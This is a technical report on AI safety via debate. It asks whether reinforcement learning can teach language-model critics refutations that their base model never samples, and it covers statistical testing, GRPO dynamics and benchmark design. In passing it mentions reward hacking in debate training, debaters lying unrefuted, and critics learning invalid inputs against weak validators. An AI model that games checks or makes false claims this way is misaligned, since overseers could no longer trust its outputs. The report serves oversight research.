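# Whether reinforcement learning can teach language-model debaters refutations their base model never samples

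## Debate, refutations and learning from samples

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the system that the judge declares the winner. The judge only has to follow the argument, not work out the answer. A system that makes a false claim should then lose, because its opponent will show what is wrong with the claim. The proposal is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check.

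Debate depends on the opponent coming up with the right objection. Language-model debaters are usually trained with reinforcement learning, which works on arguments the model has itself produced. It can make a good objection more frequent once the model has produced it. It is much less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach the model an objection it has never produced, and the case for debate depends on the answer.

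### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from leaving the other's mistake unchallenged. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

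The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It follows one line through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing every consideration for and against the two places. The judge treats that line as evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go players is better by watching a single game. This inference is sound only if both debaters chose the strongest replies available.

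Irving and colleagues proposed to train the debaters by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go and chess programs, in which a system improves by playing against itself. As one side gets better, the other has to improve too. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, since both can use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted this because a much stronger Alice might lie in ways that Bob could not refute. Even evenly matched debaters can leave lies unrefuted, however, because two copies of one model share the same blind spots.

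In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to play both roles in a debate about competition-style mathematics problems. As proposer (the paper's word is "generator"), the model writes a solution. As critic, it sees the problem and the solution and writes a critique. In each role, its reasoning is hidden from the opponent and the judge. The judge is a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed throughout training. It votes eight times on whether the proposer should win. The proposer's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes for the proposer give rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch trains the model to propose and half trains it to criticise.

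### Why optimal play should favour honesty

The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If Alice gives a false answer and some reply would expose the falsehood in a form the judge can check, a Bob who plays optimally finds that reply and wins. Alice therefore does better to begin with an answer that has no such reply, and a true answer is the natural candidate. In a game of two statements, Alice wins if she can find a statement that keeps the judge on her side whatever Bob replies, and Bob wins if he can find one reply that does not. They proved that with more turns and optimal play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. A judge who only checks answers directly can settle questions in NP,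 the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

The proof covers every possible reply, but a trained critic offers only the replies it tends to produce, which are far fewer. Irving and colleagues wrote that no practical system can achieve optimal play, so what matters is approximately optimal play. They asked separately whether debaters who play nearly optimally still tell the truth, and whether practical training algorithms can find such play. They also described a way for training to go backwards. Both agents become honest and lose the skill of pointing out lies because there are none to practise on, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

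The second question did not arise in their own experiment. Two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed up to six of its pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. But the debaters were not trained. They chose each pixel with a tree search that examined 10,000 continuations per move and began by giving every nonzero pixel equal weight. The rules let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which ruled out some useful moves, such as disproving an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. But the search included every allowed move from the start. Nobody can list every possible reply in a debate held in English, and a language model does not begin by giving them equal weight.

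Later work has kept the assumption and made it more explicit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lays out what a developer would have to show to use debate training as an argument that a system is safe. The first requirement on its list is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the game. The paper lists evidence that the debaters are not missing high-reward strategies (an "exploration guarantee") among the unsolved problems.

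### How a language model learns from its own samples

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

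P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any exact wording is therefore rare, but a critic's chance of producing a refutation is the combined probability of all the responses that contain it, however phrased.

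A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model during training or testing. Reinforcement learning starts from rollouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes three steps: generate several candidates, evaluate them with an external signal, and raise the probability of the successful ones. When the signal is an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer or a set of program tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term for a procedure that keeps the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the learned model of human preferences with a checking function. The objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, which keeps the trained model fairly close to its starting point.

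Suppose a model produces eight rollouts on a mathematics problem and two end in the correct answer. Those two score 1 and the others 0, and the update makes responses like the two more likely and responses like the six less likely. If all eight fail, there is no success to make more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the standard algorithms learn only from responses the current model has generated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the field, describes exploration as the main difficulty of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Automatic checks give cleaner rewards than human preferences do, but positive rewards may be rare, and the model has to find them in a very large space of responses. How much the learning signal weakens as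 successes get rarer depends on the algorithm.

Debate training bases the reward on a judge's verdict, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases it on whether the output passes a check. In both, the model learns only from its own samples, so a critic learns only from critiques it wrote. Most of the evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a model comes from RLVR, because a reliable check lets researchers count successes before and after training.

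The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion. A claim that an argument is new relative to the base model means little unless one knows which model that is. Some base models have only been through pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text, while others have been trained further. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained models for mathematics but from instruction-tuned ones for code and images. Kenton and colleagues started from a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses.

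The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its rollouts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Pass@k reflects how a model usually performs when k is small and comes closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all as k grows. Estimating pass@k for large k from a limited number of samples takes some care.

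Pass@k stops being informative when k is too large. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct chain of reasoning. They regard values such as 128 or 1,024 as realistic. "Never sampled" therefore has to mean that a response did not appear within a stated number of samples under stated settings, not that it has probability zero.

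### A refutation that small cases miss

Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. Euler drew attention to this polynomial in 1772, and the early evidence for the claim is excellent. Heffernan, Lord and MacHale (2024), in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, tabulate the values for n = 0 to 39, running from 41 up to 1601, and all forty are prime. Then comes n = 40:

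40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681

In debate, a refutation must correctly identify why a claim is false, in a way the judge can check. For example, "n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41²" refutes the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. A judge who would never have thought of 40 can confirm this with simple arithmetic. "This claim is wrong" is true but gives the judge nothing to check. "n = 20 gives 461, which is not prime" has the form of a refutation but is mistaken, since 461 is prime. A judge who is short of time or weak at arithmetic might accept it anyway.

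Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find counterexamples and prove them correct in the proof-checking language Lean. Their paper, *Learning to Disprove*, describes the task as guess-and-check. For Euler's polynomial the check is trivial, so success depends on the guess. A critic that tries only values from 0 to 39 will fail whether it gets a thousand rollouts or a million, and its failures will look like support for the false claim. Heffernan and colleagues list 14 values from 0 to 100 that give composite numbers (40, 41, 44, 49 and so on up to 96), so a critic that picks a number uniformly from that range will succeed about one time in seven. The critics try different numbers, though they may know the same arithmetic.

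A debater can also refute the claim without trying values one after another. At n = 41, every term of n² + n + 41 is a multiple of 41, so the sum is a multiple of 41 larger than 41, and therefore not prime. *The Bateman-Horn Conjecture* (2018), a survey of prime values of polynomials, uses the same idea to prove in a few lines that no non-constant polynomial in one variable takes only prime values. A model could handle divisibility and substitution separately and still never combine them when faced with this claim.

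Training has nothing to reinforce in the critic stuck below 40. Li and colleagues met the same obstacle on harder problems. When their models failed to produce correct counterexamples, the reward vanished and performance levelled off at a low success rate. If the critic in a debate has no sound reply to a false claim, the judge will probably side with the proposer, and training then rewards the proposer for making that claim.

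Euler's polynomial serves here only to illustrate a refutation that the model in question does not habitually produce. Current models know this particular example well. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, Zumkeller (2011), *A202018 a(n) = n^2 + n + 41*, lists 1681 among the polynomial's values, and models now settle much harder questions from the same encyclopedia. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave several models 492 open conjectures, with a budget of $50 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, proving some and disproving others.

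If none of a critic's rollouts in training contains the refutation, the reward cannot have strengthened that argument directly. It may have strengthened a related habit, such as looking for values that give every term a common factor, if the critic occasionally tried this on other claims and earned reward for it. That habit could later lead the critic to n = 41, or it could stay limited to the claims on which it was learned.

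## How to test whether a debater has learned a new refutation

If a critic never refutes a certain false claim before training and often refutes it afterwards, training may have taught it the refutation. Alternatively, the base model may have produced the refutation too rarely for a small sample to catch, or expressed the right argument in a format the grader didn't expect. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to plan the comparison before training starts. They collect false claims with known flaws, decide what counts as a refutation, sample the base model many times, and calculate the highest success rate consistent with its failures. Then they train the critic, sample it in the same way, and count the refutations it has gained and lost.

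Most parts of this test come from published work on mathematical counterexamples, program bugs and RLVR. This report combines them into one test for debate critics and adds the worked comparisons, the requirement that a critic defend the correct answer as well as find a failing case, and the check that samples the base model twice. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), which studies how a base model's abilities predict the results of later training, recommends taking all measurements of the base model and fixing any thresholds before looking at the trained model.

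### Collecting false claims with known flaws

Each claim in the test needs evidence that a refutation exists. Without it, a critic's failure might only mean that the claim is true.

Programming contests are a good source of errors to refute, because a rejected program has been shown to fail on some input. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 324 wrong submissions to the contest site Codeforces. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used 173 faulty programs written by language models, each of which passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests for its problem. Errors in model-written programs are probably closer to what a critic meets in debate training, where the proposer is also a model.

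Researchers can make false mathematical claims by deleting an assumption from a theorem. Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 candidate claims this way. If the deleted assumption was necessary, the new claim is false and its flaw is known in advance. Any counterexample must violate the deleted assumption, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. But some assumptions are redundant, and deleting one of those leaves a true claim. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) started with 18,262 candidates from undergraduate algebra and analysis and kept the 4,707 for which a stronger model had written a working program to check counterexamples. Only 2,389 of those already had a counterexample that passed its program's check. The 201 claims in the final test came from this smaller group, which is less likely to include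 true claims.

Common ways of filtering a dataset can remove the claims this test most needs, those whose refutations a model rarely finds. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find inputs that expose bugs. They first drew eight attempts at each task from a 32-billion-parameter model and discarded the tasks on which all eight succeeded or all eight failed. This makes sense for training, because such tasks give a weak learning signal. But if the filtering model finds a claim's refutation only 1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and the claim will be discarded before the test.

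The set should also include true claims that resemble the false ones, to test whether the critic can tell when there is nothing to refute.

### Verdicts, located errors and refutations

A debater might claim that if continuous functions f₁, f₂, … converge at every point of the interval from 0 to 1, their limit is continuous. The claim omits one word from a standard theorem, which requires the functions to converge uniformly, meaning that they approach the limit at a common rate across the whole interval. A critic who replies "the claim is false" has given a correct verdict, and one who replies "convergence at every point need not be uniform" has also located the error. A critic could refute the claim with a counterexample that a judge can check without knowing the theorem, such as fₙ(x) = xⁿ, whose limit is 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

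A critic that always answers "wrong" gets every verdict right on a set of false claims, and training can push a model toward that answer. Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on counterexamples to false claims, then tested it on 347 true theorems. It labeled 70% of them false. The original model had labeled only 2.6% false, but it ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62%. The fine-tuned model even gave xⁿ as a counterexample to the true theorem about continuous limits. The same example was a valid refutation in the previous paragraph, but it fails here because xⁿ does not meet the theorem's convergence assumption. A grader therefore has to check that a counterexample satisfies every assumption of the claim and violates its conclusion.

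Repeated sampling makes verdicts even less informative. A critic that answers by tossing a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9%. The location of an error is only slightly harder to guess. A critic that names a random step of a ten-step solution has a pass@50 of more than 99%. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, found the same effect with numerical answers. On one set of probability problems, where the answers took only 30 different values, a base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a chosen fraction of its attempts, so that occasional lucky answers have little effect on the score. Luck matters less for a complete counterexample, because one that passes the check proves the claim false even if the critic guessed it.

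Refutations written as prose need closer reading, because a correct conclusion can rest on bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of their models' reasoning by hand for this reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that models answering hard science questions reached between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of their correct answers through shortcuts instead of a derivation. The true shares are probably higher, because the detector missed some cases. Qu recommends checking a random sample of the base model's successes by hand and reporting how many turn out to be false. The trained critic's successes need the same check. The judge from the debate should not do this grading, because training has taught the critic to win that judge's votes.

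The three grades can give quite different results. Bansal and colleagues asked twelve models to decide whether a program was faulty and, if so, to write a test that exposed the fault. On average, the models gave the right verdict 71.4% of the time, but gave both the right verdict and a valid failing test only 49.9% of the time. Even the 71.4% may overstate their ability, because the published percentages are consistent with a test that used only the 173 faulty programs. On such a test, a model that always answered "faulty" would have scored 100%.

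Recording partial success separately is also safer than blending it into one score, particularly if that score is also used as the training reward. Zouak and colleagues trained two versions of their model with reinforcement learning. One version earned a reward only when its counterexample made the conclusion false. The other also earned partial credit when its counterexample met the claim's remaining assumptions. Both produced valid counterexamples to about half of the false claims. But when shown true theorems in the training format, the version without partial credit recognised 65% as true, and the version with it only 34%. Partial credit gave the model a reason to offer a counterexample to every claim, because a wrong one could now earn more than declining to give one. Without partial credit, it earned no more.

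### REFUTE and newer tests of checkable refutation

REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues' benchmark of Codeforces submissions, is a good example of how to grade refutations because nobody has to assess an explanation. The model receives a problem and a wrong program, and writes code that generates an input on which the program should fail. A small program called a validator checks that the input obeys the problem's rules. The wrong program and a trusted reference solution then run on that input, and the model has refuted the wrong program if its answer is incorrect.

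The best model in the 2025 REFUTE study refuted fewer than 9% of the submissions, although it could solve roughly 48% of the same problems from scratch. Later studies report much higher rates. When Bansal and colleagues told models that a program was faulty, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid failing test for 79.8% of the programs, and the average over twelve models was 61.3%. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can run code and revise its attempts. Using DeepSeek V3.2, it broke 64.83% of a set of flawed submissions. The three benchmarks use different programs and conditions, so the difference between 9% and 80% does not measure progress exactly. But it does make the REFUTE scores unreliable for estimating what a present-day base model can refute, especially as newer models have since replaced those tested in early 2026.

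The validator must reject inputs that break a problem's rules, because such an input can crash a wrong program without exposing its error. Shi and colleagues found that only 71.4% of the test cases in CodeContests, a dataset of programming problems, obeyed the rules of their problems. A critic trained against a weak validator could learn to write invalid inputs, and its score would rise as if it had learned new refutations.

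REFUTE uses a reference solution to supply the right answer for any input the model comes up with. A judge in a real debate has no reference solution, and a judge who had one could simply compare the two programs. The critic therefore has to state the correct output and give the judge some way to confirm it.

Gan and colleagues come closer to this requirement. They record whether an input triggers the bug, whether the model predicts the correct output for it, and whether both are true. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and self-distillation, in which the model learns to match its own predictions made with extra information. On 437 programming tasks, the share of attempts that met both conditions rose from 10.98% to 28.83%, a factor of about 2.6. The share that triggered the bug rose from 22.88% to 41.19%, a factor of 1.8. Among the attempts that triggered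 the bug, the share with the correct output rose from about 48% to 70%, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5. So a good part of the improvement came from predicting the correct output for inputs that already triggered the bug, which a single success rate would not have shown.

### Estimating how often the base model succeeds

Once the grading is settled, researchers draw n responses to each claim from the base model and count the c that contain a valid refutation. They can then estimate pass@k for any k up to n. The standard estimator, which Qu credits to Chen and colleagues (2021), is

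pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k responses from the n on record, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The formula gives the fraction of groups that contain at least one success.

Suppose that 2 of 1,024 responses refute the claim, and the question is how often a batch of 256 would contain a refutation. A random group of 256 misses one of the successes with probability 768/1,024, and then misses the other with probability 767/1,023. Therefore

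pass@256 = 1 − (768 × 767) / (1,024 × 1,023) ≈ 0.44

The estimator above is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. A simpler method uses the observed rate of 2/1,024 to compute 1 − (1 − 2/1,024)²⁵⁶, or about 39%, but its estimates are too low on average.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. Two successes in 1,024 samples are compatible, at 95% confidence, with true success rates from about 0.02% to 0.7%, and so with pass@256 values from about 6% to 84%. Published curves are usually smoother because they average over hundreds of problems, but averaging does not make the estimate for a single new refutation more precise. Papers should therefore report the raw counts for each claim alongside any average.

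### When the base model never succeeds

If c is zero, the estimator returns zero for every k. This is still an estimate, and the true rate may be higher. A model that refutes the claim with probability p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model produces no refutations in 1,024 responses, its success rate is below about 0.29%, or 1 in 340, with 95% confidence. A model with that rate would produce three refutations in that many responses on average, but would produce none about one time in twenty.

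By the approximation 3/n, researchers need about 30,000 failures in a row on a claim to rule out a success rate of 1 in 10,000. For 200 claims, that is six million responses. They can reduce this total by drawing 1,024 responses to every claim and then sampling much more heavily on only the claims that still have no success.

The bound applies only to the claims and settings that the researchers sampled. Qu tested a small Gemma model on 150 problems that each required a sequence of simple operations on strings of digits. The model failed in all 9,600 attempts, 64 per problem. After reinforcement learning on other problems of the same type, it succeeded in 47.6% of attempts on the test problems. However, before training, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so there were a few successes for the reward to reinforce. Researchers who want to know whether the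 reward could have reinforced a type of refutation should therefore sample the base model on the training claims too.

### Sampling again after training

Suppose the base model produced no refutation of some claim in 1,024 responses, and the trained critic produces 12 in 1,024. The increase itself is almost certainly real. If the two models had the same success rate, each success would be equally likely to come from either model, and the probability that all 12 came from the critic would be 1 in 4,096.

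How large the increase was is much less certain. The later rate is about 1.17%, and the base model's could have been as high as 0.29%. The result is therefore compatible with a fourfold increase in a refutation that the base model already produced. A larger sample beforehand would permit a stronger conclusion:

| Base model's record on the claim | Highest rate it allows, at 95% confidence | Smallest increase if the trained rate is 1.17% |
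|---|---|---|
| 0 in 8 | 31% | no increase shown |
| 0 in 64 | 4.6% | no increase shown |
| 0 in 1,024 | 0.29% | about 4 times |
| 0 in 10,000 | 0.030% | about 39 times |
| 0 in 100,000 | 0.0030% | about 390 times |

The last column treats the trained critic's success rate as exact. If we also account for chance in its 12 successes, the fourfold figure falls to about 3.5 and the 390-fold figure to about 340.

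Even a rise of several hundredfold does not prove that the base model's rate was zero. Researchers who keep every training rollout can get more evidence by finding the first one that contains the refutation. If it appeared early, when the critic had barely changed, training probably found a rare refutation and made it common. If it appeared only after the critic had improved on related claims, the critic more likely built the refutation from something it had learned elsewhere.

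Training can also make a model lose refutations. If the base model refuted 120 of 200 claims within the sampling budget and the trained critic refutes 124, the critic may have gained 4 and lost none, or gained 34 and lost 30. The average hardly distinguishes these outcomes, but the difference matters a great deal for debate because each lost refutation lets the proposer again make a false claim without being refuted. Later work has counted such gains and losses for solutions to mathematics and programming problems.

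Chance alone produces apparent gains and losses. Suppose the base model refutes each of 100 false claims once in 1,000 responses on average. In a sample of 1,024 responses per claim, about 36 claims will have no successful refutation. A second sample from the same untrained model will include a refutation for about 23 of those 36, while about 23 other claims will have a success only in the first sample. Without any training, the model would seem to have gained 23 refutations and lost 23. Researchers can correct for this by sampling the base model twice, counting the apparent gains and losses between the two samples, and attributing to training only those beyond that number.

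Researchers also have to decide when two refutations count as different. Against the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the values n = 40 and n = 44 are different inputs, but a critic that has started trying larger numbers will find both. The argument that 41 divides every term when n = 41 uses a different idea. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) has a workable rule for programs, which is to run each test input on a fixed collection of wrong programs, grouped by how they misbehave. Two inputs that expose the same kind of misbehaviour count once, and one input that exposes several kinds counts for each of them. For arguments in prose, people would have to draw up such groups by hand, preferably without knowing which model wrote each argument.

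### Ruling out other explanations

The training experiment by Zouak and colleagues comes close to the test described here, and it shows why the comparison needs controls. The original model found a counterexample within eight attempts for 49% of the test claims. This rose to 64% after supervised fine-tuning and 68% after reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model, it added only four of the 19 points gained, which is within the margin of error. The fine-tuning examples relied on counterexamples from a stronger model, so fine-tuning could have introduced new ideas. Reinforcement learning had a clearer effect on single attempts, raising the success rate from 35% to 50%. Compared with the fine-tuned model, it appears to have made existing counterexamples more frequent rather than added new ones. Eight attempts are too few to settle this, since a model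 that fails all eight could still have a success rate as high as 31%.

Part of the earlier gain came from formatting. In 55% of its responses to the test claims, the base model did not put its answer inside the required tags, so the grader had nothing to check. Fine-tuning almost eliminated this problem. The base model may therefore have already been able to produce some of the counterexamples that appeared after fine-tuning. A fair baseline requires giving the base model worked examples of the format or using a program to reformat its answers.

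Changing the prompt can uncover refutations without any training. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested exposed 61.3% of the faults when told that the program was faulty, and 49.9% when they had to decide whether it was. A debate critic is told to argue against the proposer, so the base model should receive the same instructions. Researchers should try several prompts on the base model and count a refutation as already available if any of them produces it.

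Temperature, written T, is a sampling setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. The sampling software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a refutation depends on one unusual step, to which the model gives a probability of 1%, against 99% for the usual step. At T = 1, the model takes the unusual step once in 100 responses. At T = 0.7, which Zouak and colleagues used for repeated sampling, it takes that step about once in 700. A base model sampled at the lower temperature could easily appear to lack a refutation that it produces regularly at the higher one. The base model and the trained debater should therefore be sampled at the same temperatures, and at more than one, since training can change which temperature suits a model best.

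A model can find more refutations by reasoning for longer, without any change to its weights. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of the flawed submissions when it reasoned before answering and 23.76% when it did not. If training has made the critic's responses longer, some of its improvement may come from the extra reasoning. Researchers can partly control for this by setting the same length limit for both models. They can also give both models the same total number of tokens. If the trained critic writes 4,000 tokens per response and the base model writes 1,000, the base model gets four responses for each one from the critic.

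**Fine-tuning on the base model's own successes.** Researchers can fine-tune a copy of the base model on the valid refutations that the original produced before training, then compare the copy with the critic trained by reinforcement learning. If the copy gains the same refutations, imitating existing successes was enough to produce them, and nothing discovered during reinforcement learning was necessary. The copy should go through only one round, because from the second round on, the successes come from a model that has already changed. The procedure then becomes a way of exploring and no longer works as a control. Li and colleagues used this repeated version as their main training method, generating new attempts after each round and fine-tuning on those that passed the check.

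A test should include kinds of flaw that were absent from training. Keeping the test claims out of training prevents a critic from memorising their refutations, and Gan and colleagues also keep out every wrong program for a test problem. But a critic could still learn one pattern and apply it everywhere. All the false claims that Zouak and colleagues used are theorems with an assumption removed, so a critic can do well by asking which assumption is missing. Their model improved in all six areas of mathematics in the test. In real analysis, which made up only 6.7% of the reinforcement-learning data, its success rate doubled from 23% to 46%, and they take this as a sign of a transferable skill. But the test had only 13 claims in real analysis, so the model went from about three successes to six, and those claims had the same kind of flaw as the rest.

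A stricter test would leave whole kinds of flaw out of training. For example, the critic might train on theorems with missing assumptions and then be tested on proofs that divide by zero or rely on the converse of what was shown. Success would be evidence of a more general ability to find errors. A critic that failed might still have learned new refutations for the kinds of flaw it trained on, but its training would help little once a proposer began making other kinds of mistake.

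## When a rare refutation gets reinforced

Suppose a critic writes a valid refutation of a certain false claim, in any wording, in a fraction p of its rollouts, and a perfect checker gives every valid refutation a reward of 1 and every other response a reward of 0. Debates use a fallible judge, which causes other problems, but assuming a perfect checker lets us calculate how reinforcement learning changes p. If p starts out very small, training on this claim alone will probably leave p unchanged, though training on other claims may still raise it.

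### What the critic learns from one group of rollouts

The expected reward on this claim is p, since a fraction p of the rollouts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that increases p fastest. This direction is the gradient of p, written ∇p, and it equals an average over the model's own responses:

∇p = average of r(y) × ∇log π(y)

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, π(y) is the probability of y under the model, and ∇log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely. Failures have a reward of 0, so only successes contribute to the average. A training run estimates this average from a few rollouts, so the estimate is zero if none of them succeeds.

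A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. It gives each rollout an "advantage", which then multiplies that rollout's ∇log π(y):

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of eight with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, in general, each success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. A lone success in a group of eight therefore gets about 2.65 times the advantage of each success in a group of eight with four successes.

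If all eight rollouts fail, each reward equals the mean and each advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group with equal rewards. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation makes no difference, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out, because the numerator is already zero.

The failures in such a group can vary widely. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at a problem the model could tackle by running code. Four attempts ran out of space before running any code, and a fifth ended after one unsuccessful try. The other three ran code repeatedly but settled on a flawed algorithm. GRPO's update was exactly zero for all eight. Similarly, a critic that finds the missing assumption in a claim but makes a small mistake in its counterexample learns no more than one that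 writes nonsense, unless another rollout in the group succeeds.

The probability that a group of G rollouts contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^G

With p = 0.0001 and G = 8, about 0.08% of groups, or one in 1,250, would contain a refutation. The critic would need about 6,900 rollouts on the claim for an even chance of producing one. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 80% of groups contain both successes and failures when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82, a range that corresponds to groups of eight.

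A training run covers many claims, so it will sample some rare refutations by luck. If each of 10,000 claims has p = 0.0001, one pass with eight rollouts per claim will produce about eight refutations. The critic can learn from these, but nobody can predict which claims they will refute, and more than 99.9% of the claims will produce no refutation to learn from.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO over the course of training and finds that relative performance is lower when more problems have only failed rollouts, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the calculation, but it is weak evidence that the failed groups cause the lower performance, because a weaker model fails on more problems anyway.

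*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two of several methods for handling groups in which every response fails. DAPO draws new samples when all the rewards in a group are equal, which helps if success is moderately rare, but at p = 0.0001 it would take 1,250 groups on average to find a success. RL-ZVP instead creates nonzero advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token. This keeps the model changing, but the reward still contains no information about which unseen response would succeed.

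An algorithm can also compare rewards with a fixed baseline above zero, so that failures count as worse than expected and become less likely. If each response has its own adjustable score, the probability that failures lose is shared among all other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. Eliminating failures that make up half of the probability would therefore only double p. *Max Out GRPO Signal* instead gives the model the beginning of a reference solution, which makes some previously unlearnable problems learnable. A critic trained this way might well learn a new refutation, but part of it would have come from outside the model.

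### How long a rare refutation stays rare

Sampling is only part of the difficulty. Even with an exact gradient, which would require unlimited rollouts, a rare response gains probability very slowly.

Consider a model with two possible responses, a refutation and a failure. The model gives the refutation an adjustable score z and the failure a fixed score of 0, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

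p = e^z / (1 + e^z)

If z rises slightly, p rises at the rate dp/dz = p(1 − p). Since the expected reward is p, training increases z at that same rate, so dz/dt = p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Time t here is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. If both scores can change, everything happens twice as fast.

For small p, the rate is roughly p². One factor of p is there because the model rarely samples the refutation. The other is there because a given change in z has little effect on a small probability. Solving the equation gives the time needed to rise from a small starting value p₀ to 50%:

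t ≈ 1/p₀ + 2 ln(1/p₀) − 1

A refutation that starts at 1% takes about 108 units of time, and one that starts at 0.01% takes about 10,000. The first doubling, from 0.01% to 0.02%, takes about half of those 10,000 units, and about 99% of them pass before p reaches 1%. The training curve would therefore look flat for a long time and then rise fairly suddenly. A flat curve is weak evidence that the critic will never learn the refutation, although most runs will end before the critic learns it.

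A competing response that earns almost as much can delay the rise further. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies exact gradients for models that give each action its own score. It proves that the remaining shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during training. In one example, three actions earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, training is close to the best action after 100 updates. With 1%, 5% and 94%, it needs more than 7,000, because it first moves towards the action that earns 0.9. Unlike a perfect checker, a debate judge might score a vague objection almost as highly as a correct refutation.

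### Giving rare successes more weight

The slow start comes partly from the choice of objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, while maximum likelihood, the usual objective in pretraining, maximises log p. The two gradients point in the same direction on a single claim but differ in size:

∇log p = ∇p / p

For a refutation that the model samples with probability 0.0001, the maximum-likelihood gradient is 10,000 times as large as the expected-reward gradient. When the model trains on many claims at once, the larger gradient directs more of the training towards claims the model rarely refutes.

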